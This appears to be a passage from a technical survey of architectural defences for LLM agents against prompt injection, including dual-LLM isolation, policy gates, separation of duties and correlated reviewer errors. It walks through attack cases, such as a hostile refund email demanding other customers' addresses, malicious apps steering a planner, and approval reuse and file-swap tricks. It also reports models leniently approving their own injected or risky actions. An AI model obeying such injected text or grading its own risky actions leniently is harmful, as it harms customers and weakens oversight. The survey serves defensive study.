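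OWASP's *Artificial Intelligence Security Verification Standard (AISVS)* is more detailed. OWASP, a community that publishes guidance on software security, modelled it on its standard for web applications. Version 1.0 has 12 chapters containing 191 testable requirements, each assigned to one of three levels of assurance. The shop's assistant falls at the second level or above because it handles personal data and talks to customers. One requirement, familiar to any administrator, is to change agents' credentials on a schedule. Other chapters cover training data, stored memories and resistance to adversarial input, among other topics.

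OWASP expects organisations to use AISVS for testable technical controls alongside NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, which covers governance. NIST's 2025 taxonomy of adversarial machine learning provides common names for attacks and mitigations. In September 2026 the OWASP GenAI Security Project (2026) released a new list of the top ten risks for LLM applications and a separate Agent Control Standard.

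A baseline helps most with faults that organisations already know how to fix, such as excessive permissions or missing logs. It cannot solve problems that have no known fix, and ETSI gives no measurements of how much compliance reduces successful attacks.

### How much of the old practice transfers?

Zhu and colleagues argued in 2024 that many existing security tools are unsuitable for direct use on generative AI. They expected attacks to resemble social engineering, the manipulation of people, more than narrow technical exploits, and thought that effective defences would need machine learning as a core tool. In June 2026 Hashemi Natanzi and Tang traced many practical failures to "familiar systems problems", including weak input validation, confused deputies, excessive privilege and insufficient logging. They considered the interface new, since natural language can carry a user's wishes,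 untrusted evidence and instructions at once.

Much of the apparent conflict arises because the papers discuss different defences. Zhu and colleagues doubted filters, parameterised queries and patches, which act on the model or its text, while Hashemi Natanzi and Tang mostly discussed the software around the model. The latter agree with Zhu and colleagues about the model itself, and list separating instructions from data as an open problem. Zhu and colleagues advised against letting models take sensitive actions, such as spending money, until better defences exist. A policy gate in front of the payment service is one way to follow that advice, if its rules can distinguish justified refunds from unjustified ones.

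Researchers disagree about access control. Zhu and colleagues doubted that developers could usually set access limits in advance. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang want developers to limit tools to the user's current task, although they admit that working out the right limits for an ambiguous request is a research problem.

Zhu and colleagues also disagree with Hashemi Natanzi and Tang about whether defences should rely on machine learning. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang prefer fixed rules outside the model wherever a rule can express the required property, and regard trained defences as a statistical supplement. Later evidence favours their view, because Nasr and colleagues broke detectors and trained models of the kind Zhu and colleagues had hoped for. Zhu and colleagues were right, however, that simple pattern-matching would fail.

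Chu holds that some threats to agents have no direct counterpart in traditional software security. One example is a document that corrupts an agent's memory during a web search and alters its behaviour weeks later in an unrelated session. Web applications have long faced a similar delay, when hostile text sits in a database until a page displays it, but the page can mark that text as something to display and never to run. Marking an agent's notes this way would make them useless, because they are useful only if they influence what the model does.

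## How can a divided design keep a stranger's text away from privileged actions?

Neither training nor filtering can guarantee that a model will ignore instructions hidden in a customer's email, so engineers can assume that the model will sometimes obey them and build the application to limit the harm. In *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025) turned this approach into a rule that once an agent has read untrusted input, it must be impossible for that input to trigger a consequential action, meaning one that harms the system or its surroundings. The rule covers the model's output as well as its tools. A reply containing a link that carries private data to an attacker's website would break the rule, as would a summary that misleads the next model that reads it.

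Beurer-Kellner and colleagues doubted that a general-purpose agent built on the current kind of language model could meet this standard, so they described six patterns for narrower agents. Each pattern limits what a stranger's text can do but makes the agent less capable.

### The six patterns

In the action-selector pattern, the model only translates a request into one of a fixed list of actions, and never sees the result. The shop could offer "send the tracking link", "send the returns form" and "pass to staff", and code would carry out whichever the model picked. A hostile email can make the model pick the wrong action but cannot add one to the list. The protection therefore depends on which actions are listed. If "refund the order in full" were one of them, a persuasive email could get the sender a refund. Developers also have to foresee every request, which loses much of the benefit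 of using a language model.

Plan-then-execute lets the model see tool results, but only after it has committed to a list of actions. Suppose a user asks an assistant to send today's schedule to their boss. The model plans to read the calendar and then email the boss at a known address. If an attacker has planted instructions in a calendar entry, the model reads them too late to add a step or change the recipient. This is control-flow integrity, the property that untrusted data cannot add actions to a plan made from trusted input. The attacker can still change the body of the email, so the boss may receive a false schedule or a request to approve something.

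The pattern gives less protection when untrusted data fills in the details of an action. If the user asks the assistant to answer an email, text hidden in that email could make the assistant search for extra private information and conceal it in the reply using invisible characters. Tools that look harmless can also do harm in combination. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe a file assistant that has committed to using only search and move commands, but an attacker could still make it move sensitive files to a public network drive.

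Plan-then-execute does not suit the shop well, because whether a case calls for a refund depends on the email. A plan written before any model reads the email must either leave refunds out or include a refund step every time. If it includes the step, the email can influence the amount.

The map-reduce pattern suits jobs that involve many documents. An isolated model without dangerous tools reads each document and returns a small result, and another step combines the results. For example, if an agent must email this month's invoices to the accounts department, a separate model reads each file and answers only whether it is an invoice. A malicious file may be wrongly included, but it cannot affect how the agent treats the other files. The combining step can be ordinary code, or a model that receives only code-checked results, such as numbers. The shop could use this pattern to count complaints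 about a product. A hostile email could then falsify only its own entry, but an attacker could still add 200 false entries by sending 200 emails.

The dual-LLM pattern is more general. The software developer Simon Willison proposed it in April 2023 in *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants* (Willison, 2023). It divides the work between a privileged model, which can use tools but never reads untrusted text, and a quarantined model, which reads untrusted text but has no tools. Ordinary code, which Willison called the controller, passes work between them.

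When the user asks for a summary of the latest email, the privileged model issues instructions to fetch the email, store it as `$VAR1`, and summarize `$VAR1`. The controller puts the email's text into the quarantined model's prompt, stores the output as `$VAR2`, and notifies the privileged model only that the summary is ready. The privileged model then issues an instruction to display `$VAR2`, and the controller fills in the text. The privileged model receives only the variables' names, not their contents. Willison allowed one exception, for output that code can verify, such as one category from a fixed set.

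An attacker who controls the quarantined model can still decide what the summary contains. The summary could urge the user to paste a block of encoded private data into a website, or reveal any private data that the controller put in the same context. Willison called the proposal "pretty bad" because it makes assistants harder to build and less pleasant to use, and because one programming mistake that leaks untrusted text to the privileged model would defeat its purpose. Google DeepMind's CaMeL system, published in 2025, addresses another flaw in the design.

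Beurer-Kellner and colleagues add two patterns. In code-then-execute, the privileged model writes a complete program that calls tools and quarantined models, and the program then runs on the untrusted data. An attacker can still alter the contents of whatever the program sends. Context minimisation deals with hostile users. For example, a customer might ask a car dealer's chatbot for a quote and slip in a demand for a large discount. The model turns the request into a database query, and code removes the customer's words before the model writes the reply. The customer can influence which query runs but not how the model presents the result.

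### One hostile email in the shop

Willison's pattern assumes that a trusted user gives the instructions. The shop's assistant has no such user, because the person writing to it is the stranger. The shop therefore has to set the trusted instructions in advance and apply them to every email.

Suppose a customer writes that the $35 kettle in order 48213 arrived cracked. In another paragraph, addressed to the assistant, the customer writes that the refund policy has changed, that they are due $200, and that the reply must list the addresses of the last ten customers.

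In the monolithic version, if the model follows the instructions in the extra paragraph, it requests the last ten orders, and the code fetches them because the service account can read every order. The model copies the addresses into its reply and requests a $200 refund, which the code pays.

In the modular version described earlier, the orchestrator is ordinary code that follows a fixed routine. If the shop wants a model to plan each case, it can add a privileged model, and the email then takes this route:

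1. The orchestrator stores the email as `$EMAIL` and sends its text to the quarantined model, asking for an order number and one of four request types: refund, delivery, return or other.
2. The quarantined model answers. Even if the hostile paragraph controls it completely, it can pass on only digits and one of the four words, because the orchestrator discards anything else.
3. The orchestrator stores the number as `$ORDER` and tells the privileged model that a refund request has arrived about `$ORDER`. The privileged model plans to look up the order, propose a refund, have a reply drafted and send it to the address on the order.
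4. The orchestrator replaces `$ORDER` with 48213, fetches that one record and checks that the sender's address matches it.
5. The policy gate compares the proposed refund with the order and refuses anything above $35.
6. A quarantined model drafts the reply from `$EMAIL` and the order record, and the orchestrator stores the draft as `$REPLY`. The privileged model asks to send `$REPLY`, and code fills in the text and the address.

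The attacker gets no addresses, because no component that read the email could reach other customers' orders. The attacker may still get $35 back for an undamaged kettle, since no step checks whether it is cracked. A human clerk who handles refunds by email has the same problem. The attacker can also dictate the reply and publish a screenshot of the assistant insulting the shop's products. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues mention this risk for customer service chatbots. If the shop leaves out the address check in step 4, the attacker can name a stranger's order and trigger a refund on it.

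The privileged model can read the request type and plan accordingly, which is safe because there are only four possible types. It sees the order number only as a reference, so it can use the number but cannot base any decision on it. A designer has to decide, for every piece of information that leaves quarantine, whether the privileged model sees the value itself or only a reference to it.

### Keeping third-party apps apart

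Hostile text can also come from software the user has installed. Some assistants run apps from other companies, and each app's description, written in ordinary language, goes into the model's context. If the apps share one context, any of them can influence how the model uses the others.

*IsolateGPT* (Wu, Roesner and colleagues, 2024) gives each app its own process, memory and instance of the model, which together form a spoke. A central hub receives the user's request, selects the apps and gives each the data it needs. Spokes cannot contact each other directly. If an email app needs a file from a cloud storage app, it sends the hub a request in a fixed format, and the hub passes it on if the user consents. In one demonstration, a malicious ride-hailing app instructed the model to add $10 to a competitor's fare. The attack worked when the apps shared a context but failed when they had separate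 spokes.

Wu and colleagues then ran 1,598 attacks, most of them from a public benchmark called InjecAgent, against two systems built on GPT-4. Without isolation, 20.2% succeeded. With isolation, 7.6% got as far as a request for the user's permission, and each request carried a warning. The success rate with isolation therefore depends on how many users would approve a request despite the warning, which the test did not measure. Attacks that stay inside one app were out of scope, so IsolateGPT would do little for the shop if a single app both read the emails and issued the refunds.

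Isolation did not reduce accuracy on the test tasks that used apps. It added less than 30% to the response time for about three quarters of queries, but tasks that needed several apps took 65 seconds on average instead of 30. On a sample of queries, the isolated system cost 1.85 times as much to run.

*ACE* (Li, Mallick and colleagues, 2025) describes three attacks that get past IsolateGPT. All three exploit the hub, where a model reads the apps' descriptions while planning and their results while carrying out the plan. In one attack, a malicious fare app returned a message claiming that all such apps were compromised, and the system stopped before querying the legitimate app. Another brought back the trick with the competitor's fare. The malicious app returned an instruction, which its own model repeated word for word and the hub's model then followed. The last attack used an app description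 that told the planner to leave out the competitor.

ACE, their alternative, plans in two stages. First, a model given only the user's request writes a short program using placeholder apps that it invents, such as one that loads a document and one that summarises text. It has no information about the installed apps, so their descriptions cannot influence the program. Next, another model matches each placeholder to installed apps, assessing every pair separately so that one app's description cannot affect how another app is assessed. Code then checks where data would flow. It would reject a plan that sends bank details to an email app cleared only for personal data. Finally, each app runs in its own container and returns its result to the program as a value of a fixed type. The result never enters the planning models' context.

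With ACE, no attacker's app ran in any of the 1,054 InjecAgent cases, and the three new attacks also failed. But this protection made the system less useful. The best pairing of models chose the right app and ran it successfully in 75.2% of cases, while designs that used one model for both planning stages did so in 47.2% to 67.8%. ACE also relies on the user to label sensitive information correctly, and a malicious app can still misreport its own fare.

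### The OpenClaw experiment

These tests compare complete designs, so they do not show which part provides the protection. In March 2026, Cheng and Tsao tested two parts separately on OpenClaw, an open-source platform for running agents (*Agent Privilege Separation in OpenClaw*). They took their attacks from LLMail-Inject, a Microsoft contest in which participants wrote emails meant to make an assistant send unauthorised messages. Of 461,640 submissions, 41,173 had succeeded in the contest's first phase, and 22,899 of these were distinct. Cheng and Tsao ran all 22,899 against a single agent using gpt-5-mini, and 649 (2.83%) succeeded. They used only those 649 in the comparison.

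Cheng and Tsao's isolated design has two agents. The reader sees the emails, and its only tool stores a summary. The actor can send email but receives only that summary. Their other measure was structured messages, which have fixed fields for the sender, subject, summary and action items. They tested structured messages with a single agent, isolation alone, and both measures together.

| Attacker's aim and the agent's task | Attacks | Succeeded with structured messages only | With isolation only | With both |
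|---|---|---|---|---|
| Send a message while the agent handles 2 emails | 149 | 6 (4.0%) | 1 (0.7%) | 0 |
| Send a message while it handles 10 emails | 211 | 30 (14.2%) | 1 (0.5%) | 0 |
| Send a message while it searches a document store | 116 | 7 (6.0%) | 0 | 0 |
| Leak a budget figure from the document store | 173 | 49 (28.3%) | 0 | 0 |
| All | 649 | 92 (14.18%) | 2 (0.31%) | 0 |

Isolation accounted for most of the drop in successful attacks because the agent that reads the hostile email has no tool for sending mail, whatever the email contains. With structured messages alone, the same agent still does both. The difference between two successes and none could easily be chance, so the experiment gives little evidence that structured messages add anything once the agents are separate.

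The test used only attacks that had beaten the single agent, so their success rate against that agent is 100% by construction. This selection also makes any other design look better than it is, because models behave somewhat randomly and an attack that succeeded once may fail on a second try. Some of the fall from 649 may therefore have nothing to do with the defence. Cheng and Tsao did not run the other 22,250 attacks against the divided designs, so we don't know how those would fare. Their estimated success rate of 0.009% against isolation across the whole pool assumes that all of those attacks would fail.

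A more serious limitation is that the attackers had not adapted to the divided design. They had written their emails for a contest that used older models and a single-agent assistant. An attacker who knew about the reader and the actor would write an email designed to survive the summary. Even without such tailoring, injected content reached the reader's summary in 63.7% of cases in the full design. The researchers had also written a filter for suspicious summaries, but during the tests it only recorded them and did not block any.

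This is not a true dual-LLM design by Willison's rule, because the privileged agent reads free text written by the agent that saw the email. The privileged agent ignored the injected content in these tests, but nothing forces it to. The experiment is good evidence that isolation stops existing attacks, but it does not support Cheng and Tsao's broader conclusion that the defence holds "regardless of how convincing any individual injection payload is". They also did not measure how many legitimate tasks the divided agent completed.

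### When the acting model needs the hidden text

Dividing an agent can keep the part that acts from getting information it needs. The shop's four request types cannot express a request for a replacement for one item, a refund for another, and delivery to a new address. The problem is worse for an agent that fixes software bugs described by strangers, because the privileged model cannot fix a bug whose description it is not allowed to read.

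*Twin Agent* (Hu, Jacob and colleagues, 2026) measured this loss on 232 bug-fixing tasks with hostile instructions planted in the bug reports. An undefended agent using GPT-5.2 solved 61.2% of the tasks but carried out the planted instructions in 97.0%. A strictly divided agent, in which the privileged half received nothing from the quarantined half, carried out none of the instructions and solved none of the tasks. Willison's pattern is less strict, since it allows references and fixed categories, but a reference to a bug report that the privileged half cannot read would not help it much.

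In their design, an Explore Agent reads the untrusted text but cannot take privileged actions, and a Safe Agent takes those actions but never sees the text. At each step, the Explore Agent sees what the Safe Agent has done so far and may send it a hint of up to 100 characters about what to do next. The hint can be short because it only has to supply what the Safe Agent is missing. In the shop, it could be "Kettle cracked; customer wants a replacement, not a refund." Code enforces the length limit, and a model checks each hint for signs of injection.

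Twin Agent solved 62.5% of the bug-fixing tasks, and none of the planted instructions succeeded. On AgentDojo, using Gemini 2.5 Flash and hints of up to 200 characters, it completed 62.9% of tasks, compared with 61.9% for the undefended agent, and cut the attack success rate from 41.5% to 0.1%. On the tasks set in the Slack messaging service, however, completion fell from 90.5% to 66.7%.

Hu and colleagues also attacked their own design. They ran an automated search for hints that would mislead the Safe Agent, then put text in the bug report ordering the Explore Agent to copy one out. The Explore Agent obeyed every time when tested alone, and 11 of the 232 full runs (4.7%) ended in the malicious action. When they repeated those 11 cases five times each, the attack never succeeded again. This offers a defender little reassurance, because an attacker can keep trying. But it shows how much chance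 can affect tests like Cheng and Tsao's, where an attack qualified by beating the baseline.

Longer hints helped the agent solve more tasks but also made attacks on it more successful. With hints of 50 or 100 characters, the agent cost about twice as much to run as the ordinary one. The design assumes that recent models are hard to mislead with a short text, and Hu and colleagues offer no formal guarantee. A 100-character hint is long enough to ask for an unjustified refund, so the shop would still need its policy gate.

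### Which products use these designs?

In August 2026, a writer from the security company Sophos claimed in the trade publication SC Media that no mainstream agent harness (the software that runs a model's tools) had adopted the dual-LLM pattern or CaMeL. The writer named Claude Code, Cursor, Hermes, GitHub Copilot Agent and Gemini CLI. The article may be sponsored content. Documents from companies that build agents show that the claim is too broad, though partly right.

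Microsoft had already released a similar design. Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026), dated 20 May, announced that its Agent Framework, a toolkit for developers, now included a system called FIDES. It labels each piece of content as trusted or untrusted and as public or private, and carries the labels through every tool call. According to *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (2025), the research behind it, FIDES can also apply the dual-LLM mechanism by hiding a tool's output in a variable and having a quarantined model extract only information of a set type. But developers have to build their agents with FIDES to get this protection, and Microsoft acknowledged that most agents in production still relied on a cautiously worded prompt or a handmade list of permitted actions.

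The claim is better supported for the coding agents on the list. Microsoft's *Information flow control moving toward secure autonomous agents* describes prototypes built on the command-line coding agent GitHub Copilot CLI, not a default feature.

GitHub has shipped a different design, Agentic Workflows, in which no privileged model plans the work. The model that reads strangers' text also proposes the actions, and the protection comes from the code that limits them. GitHub's *Under the hood* (2026) explains that everything in an ordinary automated job on its service runs at one level of trust, so a misled agent could read secrets or contact any server. Agentic Workflows instead run the agent with read-only permissions. The agent writes structured requests, and separate jobs carry out the permitted ones after it finishes. According to GitHub, even a fully compromised agent cannot change the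 repository directly. Indirect changes remain possible, because GitHub's *Safe Outputs* notes that some configurations publish content or merge code automatically.

Google's Chrome browser comes closer to the pattern, but its planning model reads web pages itself. *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome* (Parker, 2025) describes how this model proposes actions and a separate model, the User Alignment Critic, can veto them. The critic sees only a description of each proposed action and no unfiltered page content. Parker credited the dual-LLM pattern and CaMeL as partial inspirations. Chrome also limits which websites the agent may read from or act on during a task, using a check that page content cannot influence directly. The first version tracked only a single set of sites where the agent could do both. The agent is now in use, and Google describes employees automating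 tasks with Chrome's "auto browse" feature.

Chrome's planner reads untrusted text and chooses actions, so it would fail the test for a privileged model. Parker accepted that this makes it "inherently vulnerable" to injected instructions. The critic, the limits on websites and the user's confirmation of sensitive steps are meant to catch the planner's mistakes, but the critic is also a model and can make mistakes.

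## Can proposing, approving and checking be given to different parties?

In Chrome, one model proposes an action and another can veto it, which is a form of separation of duties. This protects the user only if the proposer cannot bypass the approver and the approver does not make the same mistakes as the proposer. Engineers can largely prevent bypasses. It is harder to find an approver whose mistakes are independent of the proposer's, because different models often make the same mistakes and people stop reading the requests they approve.

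### Four roles, and what an approval covers

*Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (Jing, 2026) puts four roles between an agent and the computer it works on. The planner drafts an action. The policy gate applies a file of 17 rules to allow the action, refuse it or ask a person, and treats silence as a refusal. The executor holds the privileges, checks the approval again and runs only what has passed the gate. The auditor reviews the log on a schedule and reports anything unresolved. The gate, its rules and the log are stored where the agent cannot write, because an agent that could edit them would control its own supervision.

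The shop's modular assistant merges two of these roles, because its policy gate both approves refunds and holds the payment credential. If the shop moves the credential to a separate payment program, that program can refuse any refund without a valid approval. But an attacker who controls the planner can then exploit the gap between approval and payment. If the gate approves a $35 refund on order 48213 and the payment program checks only that an approval exists for that order, the attacker could change the waiting request to $200 or send the $35 request six times.

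To prevent changes to a request after approval, the gate can store a hash of the request in the approval. A hash is a short fingerprint that differs if even one byte differs. The payment program computes the hash again just before paying and refuses if the two do not match. To prevent repeated payments, the payment program marks each approval as used and never accepts it again.

Jing added both protections only after attacks had worked without them. An early version tied the approval to a description of the action but not to the file that would run, so an agent could get a harmless script approved, replace its contents and run the replacement. In a test with a decoy file, two of seven swaps deleted the decoy. After the fix, none of the seven ran. Another version blocked only 77.8% of attempts to reuse an old approval. Making approvals single-use raised this to 100%.

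*Semantic Quorum Assurance* (He and Yu, 2026) goes further in its design for agents that manage cloud servers. It binds each approval to the hash of the proposal, the hash of its supporting evidence, and a counter that goes up whenever the system changes, so an approval lapses once the situation it was based on has changed. In the shop, this would stop the assistant from paying a refund that a clerk had already paid by phone.

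These measures guarantee that whatever runs is what the approver approved, but not that the approver was right. He and Yu prove this guarantee from stated assumptions, whereas they can only estimate how often their approvers let something harmful through.

### How much did the four roles achieve?

Jing wrote 313 test cases: 54 ordinary tasks, 74 openly dangerous operations such as deleting protected files, 122 disguised dangerous operations, 31 attacks on approvals, and 32 deliberately broken set-ups, such as a missing rules file. A disguise might be an unusually written file path, or a Python command in place of the usual one. Jing ran the cases against eight versions of the system, most of which added protection to the previous one. The main measure, effective attack success, is the share of disguised operations that a version permitted. It excludes five that could never have run, so the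 full denominator is 117.

| Version | Effective attack success | Ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| Direct execution, no gate | 98.3% | 100% |
| A gate that checks the text of each command | 43.6% | 100% |
| All four roles | 30.8% | 100% |
| All four roles, and a check of the file's bytes before it runs | 30.8% | 100% |
| The same, inside an operating-system sandbox | 7.7% | 88.9% |

The byte check made no difference here because a disguised command does not tamper with an approved file. The check did work as designed, raising the failure rate of attacks on approvals from 61.3% to 90.3%.

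Much of the final gain came from the sandbox. With every role in place, nearly a third of the disguised attacks still passed, because the gate checks how a command is written and there are many ways to write one. In the sandbox, the operating system checks which file the running program tries to change. Jing says that crediting the whole improvement to the division of roles would overstate its effect. In Cheng and Tsao's experiment, removing the reader's email tool also accounted for most of the improvement.

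One version accepted only structured requests, with a named operation and fixed fields. Only 18 of the attacks could take that form, and it permitted 22.2% of them, so the figure is not comparable with the others. The shop's refund requests already have this structure.

Jing also tested the simplest alternative, telling the model to ask first. Claude Opus 5, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and GPT-6 Astra all received the same prompt, which required explicit approval before any dangerous action, and judged 150 of the cases five times each. Together they permitted 78.1% of the dangerous operations and 94.7% of the disguised ones. Five runs of the same case agreed only 48.7% to 71.3% of the time, even with random variation set to its minimum.

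In the headline figures, including the 78.1%, Jing counts a request for confirmation as permission, on the assumption that an agent working alone would grant its own request. A model that asked, as the prompt told it to, therefore counts the same as one that went straight ahead. Jing defines a stricter count but does not use it for the main results. The lenient count also applies to the gate, and the deployed system's rate for wrongly allowing dangerous operations was 23.0%, which is a better comparison for the 78.1% than the more prominent 7.7%.

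The sandbox caused six of the 54 ordinary tasks (11.1%) to fail, though the gate had refused none of them. Jing traces the failures to mismatched lists of allowed locations. The gate allowed changes in the temporary folder and the agent's workspace, but the sandbox allowed them only in the working directory. A shop that limits refunds in two places could easily create the same kind of mismatch.

### Four defects and a log with holes in it

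Running the attacks exposed four defects in Jing's own code that no design review had caught. One let an approval remain valid after the file was swapped, and another let an agent reuse an approval. In the third, a programming error made part of the gate crash on every request, and the system treated each crash as a refusal, so the gate looked stricter even though part of it was broken.

The fourth was in the log. It recorded every step when Jing ran the cases one after another, but lost records when several processes wrote to it at once: 9.66% with two writers, 21.93% with four and 31.32% with eight. A lock that lets only one process write at a time eliminated the losses but made each write about 4.5 times slower. The program that read the log also skipped damaged lines without reporting them. A shop that handles many emails at once could lose refund records in its busiest hours, and the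 auditor would see nothing wrong in the log.

These results come from one author, who built both the system and the benchmark and ran them on a single Windows machine. Jing froze the cases before testing any version, but nobody then searched for new attacks against the finished system, which is how Nasr and colleagues broke other defences. The 7.7% also rests partly on a simulation of the sandbox. When Jing re-ran 94 of the attacks against the real one, 66 gave a usable result and five of those (7.6%) took effect. The simulation had also predicted five successes, but for different attacks. One of the attacks that took effect deleted a file on a different disk without any refusal. The prompted models were tested on a sample of 150 cases, and the system on all 313. The gap between 94.7% and 7.7% is too wide for the sampling to explain, though its exact size is uncertain.

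### Two checkers who miss the same things

Separation of duties assumes that two parties fail separately. Suppose each of two reviewers misses 10% of bad refunds. If their misses are unrelated, only 10% of 10%, or 1%, get past both. If they miss the same refunds, 10% get past both and the second reviewer adds nothing. In between, with a miss rate of *p* for each reviewer and a correlation of *ρ* between their misses, the share that both miss is

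p² + ρp(1 − p).

When the correlation is 0.3, the reviewers miss 3.7% of the bad refunds, nearly four times as many as independent reviewers would. When it is 0.5, they miss 5.5%.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared hundreds of models' answers to multiple-choice questions. On one collection covering 71 models, two models that both got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, where random choice would give a third. On another, covering 349 models, they did so 42.3% of the time, where random choice would give 12.7%. Models from the same company agreed more often, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. A team that picks the two best models available may therefore get a pair that makes especially similar mistakes. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025)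 also found that models' mistakes grow more similar as the models become more capable.

Agreement on wrong answers differs from *ρ*, but it directly affects approval because a reviewer that would have given the same wrong answer will mark it correct. Kim and colleagues found this when they used one model to grade others. The grader overstated the accuracy of models weaker than itself, especially those from its own family.

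Adding more models does not necessarily help. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%, even though at least one of the models was right on 98.4% of the questions. Models that got a question wrong picked the same wrong option 87% of the time. In forecasting, *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters.

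Software engineers had this problem long before language models. In 1986 Knight and Leveson had 27 programmers independently write the same missile-defence program, and found that the programs failed together far more often than chance would predict. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with AI coding agents, running 48 of their programs on a million inputs. At least two programs failed together on 429 inputs, compared with the 115 expected if failures were independent. The overlap remained when the agent, model or programming language changed. Many programs made the same geometrical mistake, and some failures came from an ambiguity in the specification, which every agent had read.

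Redundancy still helped. When Ron and colleagues took a majority vote in every possible group of three programs, the average number of failures fell from 387 to 131. In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) tested 12 models on 224 programming problems. Voting among five programs raised average reliability from 0.88 to 0.91, which is 44% of the gain that independent failures would have given. When all five came from one model, the share was 24%. Failures overlapped more on inputs at the limits of what a program must handle, where an independent check matters most.

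### Can a model review its own work, or a sibling's?

The simplest second party is another call to the same model. Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Attribution Bias*, asked ten models to rate actions and code for risk or correctness. Each model rated the same item either in a fresh context or later in the conversation that had produced it. Models were more lenient towards what they had just done. In one setting they were five times as likely to approve code that had followed an injected instruction. In another, a model sometimes rated the risk of disclosing a confidential document at 9 or 10 out of 10 in a fresh context, but at 0 when it had made the disclosure in its previous turn.

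Telling a model that it had written the item made little difference. The bias came from the item's position in the conversation, and giving the model more room to reason did not reliably remove it. The remedy is easy, because the orchestrator can start a new call that contains the proposal without the earlier conversation. Khullar and colleagues warn that developers usually test a reviewer on examples written by others, where the bias is weak or absent, and so overestimate how well it will judge its own work.

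A fresh context leaves the model's other weaknesses in place. In *When Does a Second Model Help?*, Song (2026) planted 150 errors in 30 programs, tutorials and presentation scripts written by Claude Opus 4.6. Two separate reviews by the same model found 42.7% of the errors, while one review by that model and one by GPT-5.4 found 56.7%. The improvement may have come from GPT-5.4 being the better reviewer rather than from mixing models, since two reviews by GPT-5.4 did nearly as well as the mixed pair. Song lists many weaknesses in the study, and the program used to match findings to errors could give credit for naming the right line without identifying the fault.

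He and Yu tried a larger panel of reviewers from different model families, with different specialities such as security or databases. The reviewers cannot make changes themselves, but some can veto a proposal. Unless past data show otherwise, the system treats two reviewers from the same family as highly or even completely correlated, and it requires more diversity for riskier changes. On 500 invented infrastructure scenarios, the panel approved 0.3% of unsafe changes, compared with 18.5% for a single reviewer, and took a median of 1.45 to 4.12 seconds depending on the risk. The safety figures exclude ambiguous scenarios, where reviewers are likely to make the same mistakes, so 0.3% is probably too low an estimate for real work.

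These tests all measure accidental mistakes. An attacker can cause correlated mistakes on purpose by writing text that misleads every model that reads it, so the shop's approving model should not read the customer's email. Chrome shields its critic in a similar way, but the critic then can't check a proposal against the page.

### Fixed code, a second model or a person?

| Approver | What it can judge | How it fails |
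|---|---|---|
| Fixed code | Whether the order exists, the amount is within the limit and the request matches its approval | Passes any harmful request that its rules do not describe |
| A second model | Whether the request makes sense given the facts of the case | Shares errors with the proposer, varies between runs, and can be misled by what it reads |
| A person | Anything a model can, and facts that nobody wrote down | Stops looking when requests are frequent, familiar or hard to understand |

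Fixed code gives the same answer every time, and persuasive wording can't change it. Jing's gate also used no model calls, while the prompted models cost an average of $0.22 per decision. But fixed code can't judge meaning. In an example from He and Yu, an agent that has to free disk space deletes a folder called "active" because it assumes the folder holds backups in progress, when it actually holds the only usable ones. The command is well formed and within the agent's permissions, so a rule has no basis for blocking it. Likewise, the shop's gate cannot check whether the kettle is cracked.

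A second model could notice that a customer has reported three cracked kettles in a month, but deciding how strict to make it is hard. *"Allow" to Achieve, Over-Privileged Inadvertently* (2026) studied agents that operate phones and answer permission requests from apps. Prompting the model to reason through whether each permission was strictly necessary nearly eliminated excessive grants, but also cut many legitimate ones.

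Most regulations and product designs default to a person as the approver, but the evidence suggests that people do this job poorly. In a randomised study, *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), participants approved 40.3% to 66.8% of prompts for actions that went beyond what the agent's task required, depending on the permission system. Participants who wrote their own permission policies had the highest approval rate, but that figure covers only the actions their policies sent to them for approval.

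The usual cause of careless approval is what researchers call approval fatigue, in which people who see many harmless requests stop examining them. Software practitioners interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) said they clicked through familiar prompts and sometimes skipped review when short of time. The study warns against software that learns from past approvals, since a long run of approvals may reflect fatigue rather than trust. Other users switch the prompts off. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files. In 80, the user had approved everything in advance, and in 31 the prompt did not reveal what the command would do. For example, a request to run `python3 setup.py` looks routine but authorises whatever the script contains.

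Asking more often can therefore make a system less safe. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) compares a guard that sends a person five actions a day with one that sends five hundred, and argues that the second can have the worse outcome. Its evidence is calculations on scored data, not observations of people, but the conclusion fits the observations above. Companies that sell agents have reached a similar view. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), Anthropic and Perplexity named approval fatigue as a core vulnerability in responses to a US government consultation, and Microsoft argued for sending people only the high-impact or uncertain actions.

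The shop can combine all three approvers. The gate refuses any refund that breaks a rule and pays small ones that satisfy every rule. A model in a fresh context, given the order history but not the email, flags unusual claims. A clerk reviews only the flagged claims, with the amount, the item and the customer's earlier refunds on one screen. An attacker who knows this will try to stay below the threshold for small refunds, so the gate also needs a daily limit on total payouts.

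### When AI writes the code and AI reviews it

On GitHub, a developer proposes a code change as a pull request, and someone else is meant to review it before it joins the main code. Selvanayagam and Ghaleb (2026), in *AI-to-AI Code Reviews of GitHub Pull Requests*, identified 2.8 million pull requests written by AI agents between January 2024 and April 2026. An AI tool had reviewed at least 248,641 of them (8.8%). The same product wrote and reviewed the change in 208,145 cases, and a different product reviewed it in 45,269, with some pull requests receiving both kinds of review. There were fewer than a hundred such reviews in the first quarter of 2025 and more than 80,000 in the third. The data do not show whether people also reviewed these changes. Two products can also run on the same underlying model, so a review by a different product may not come from a different model.

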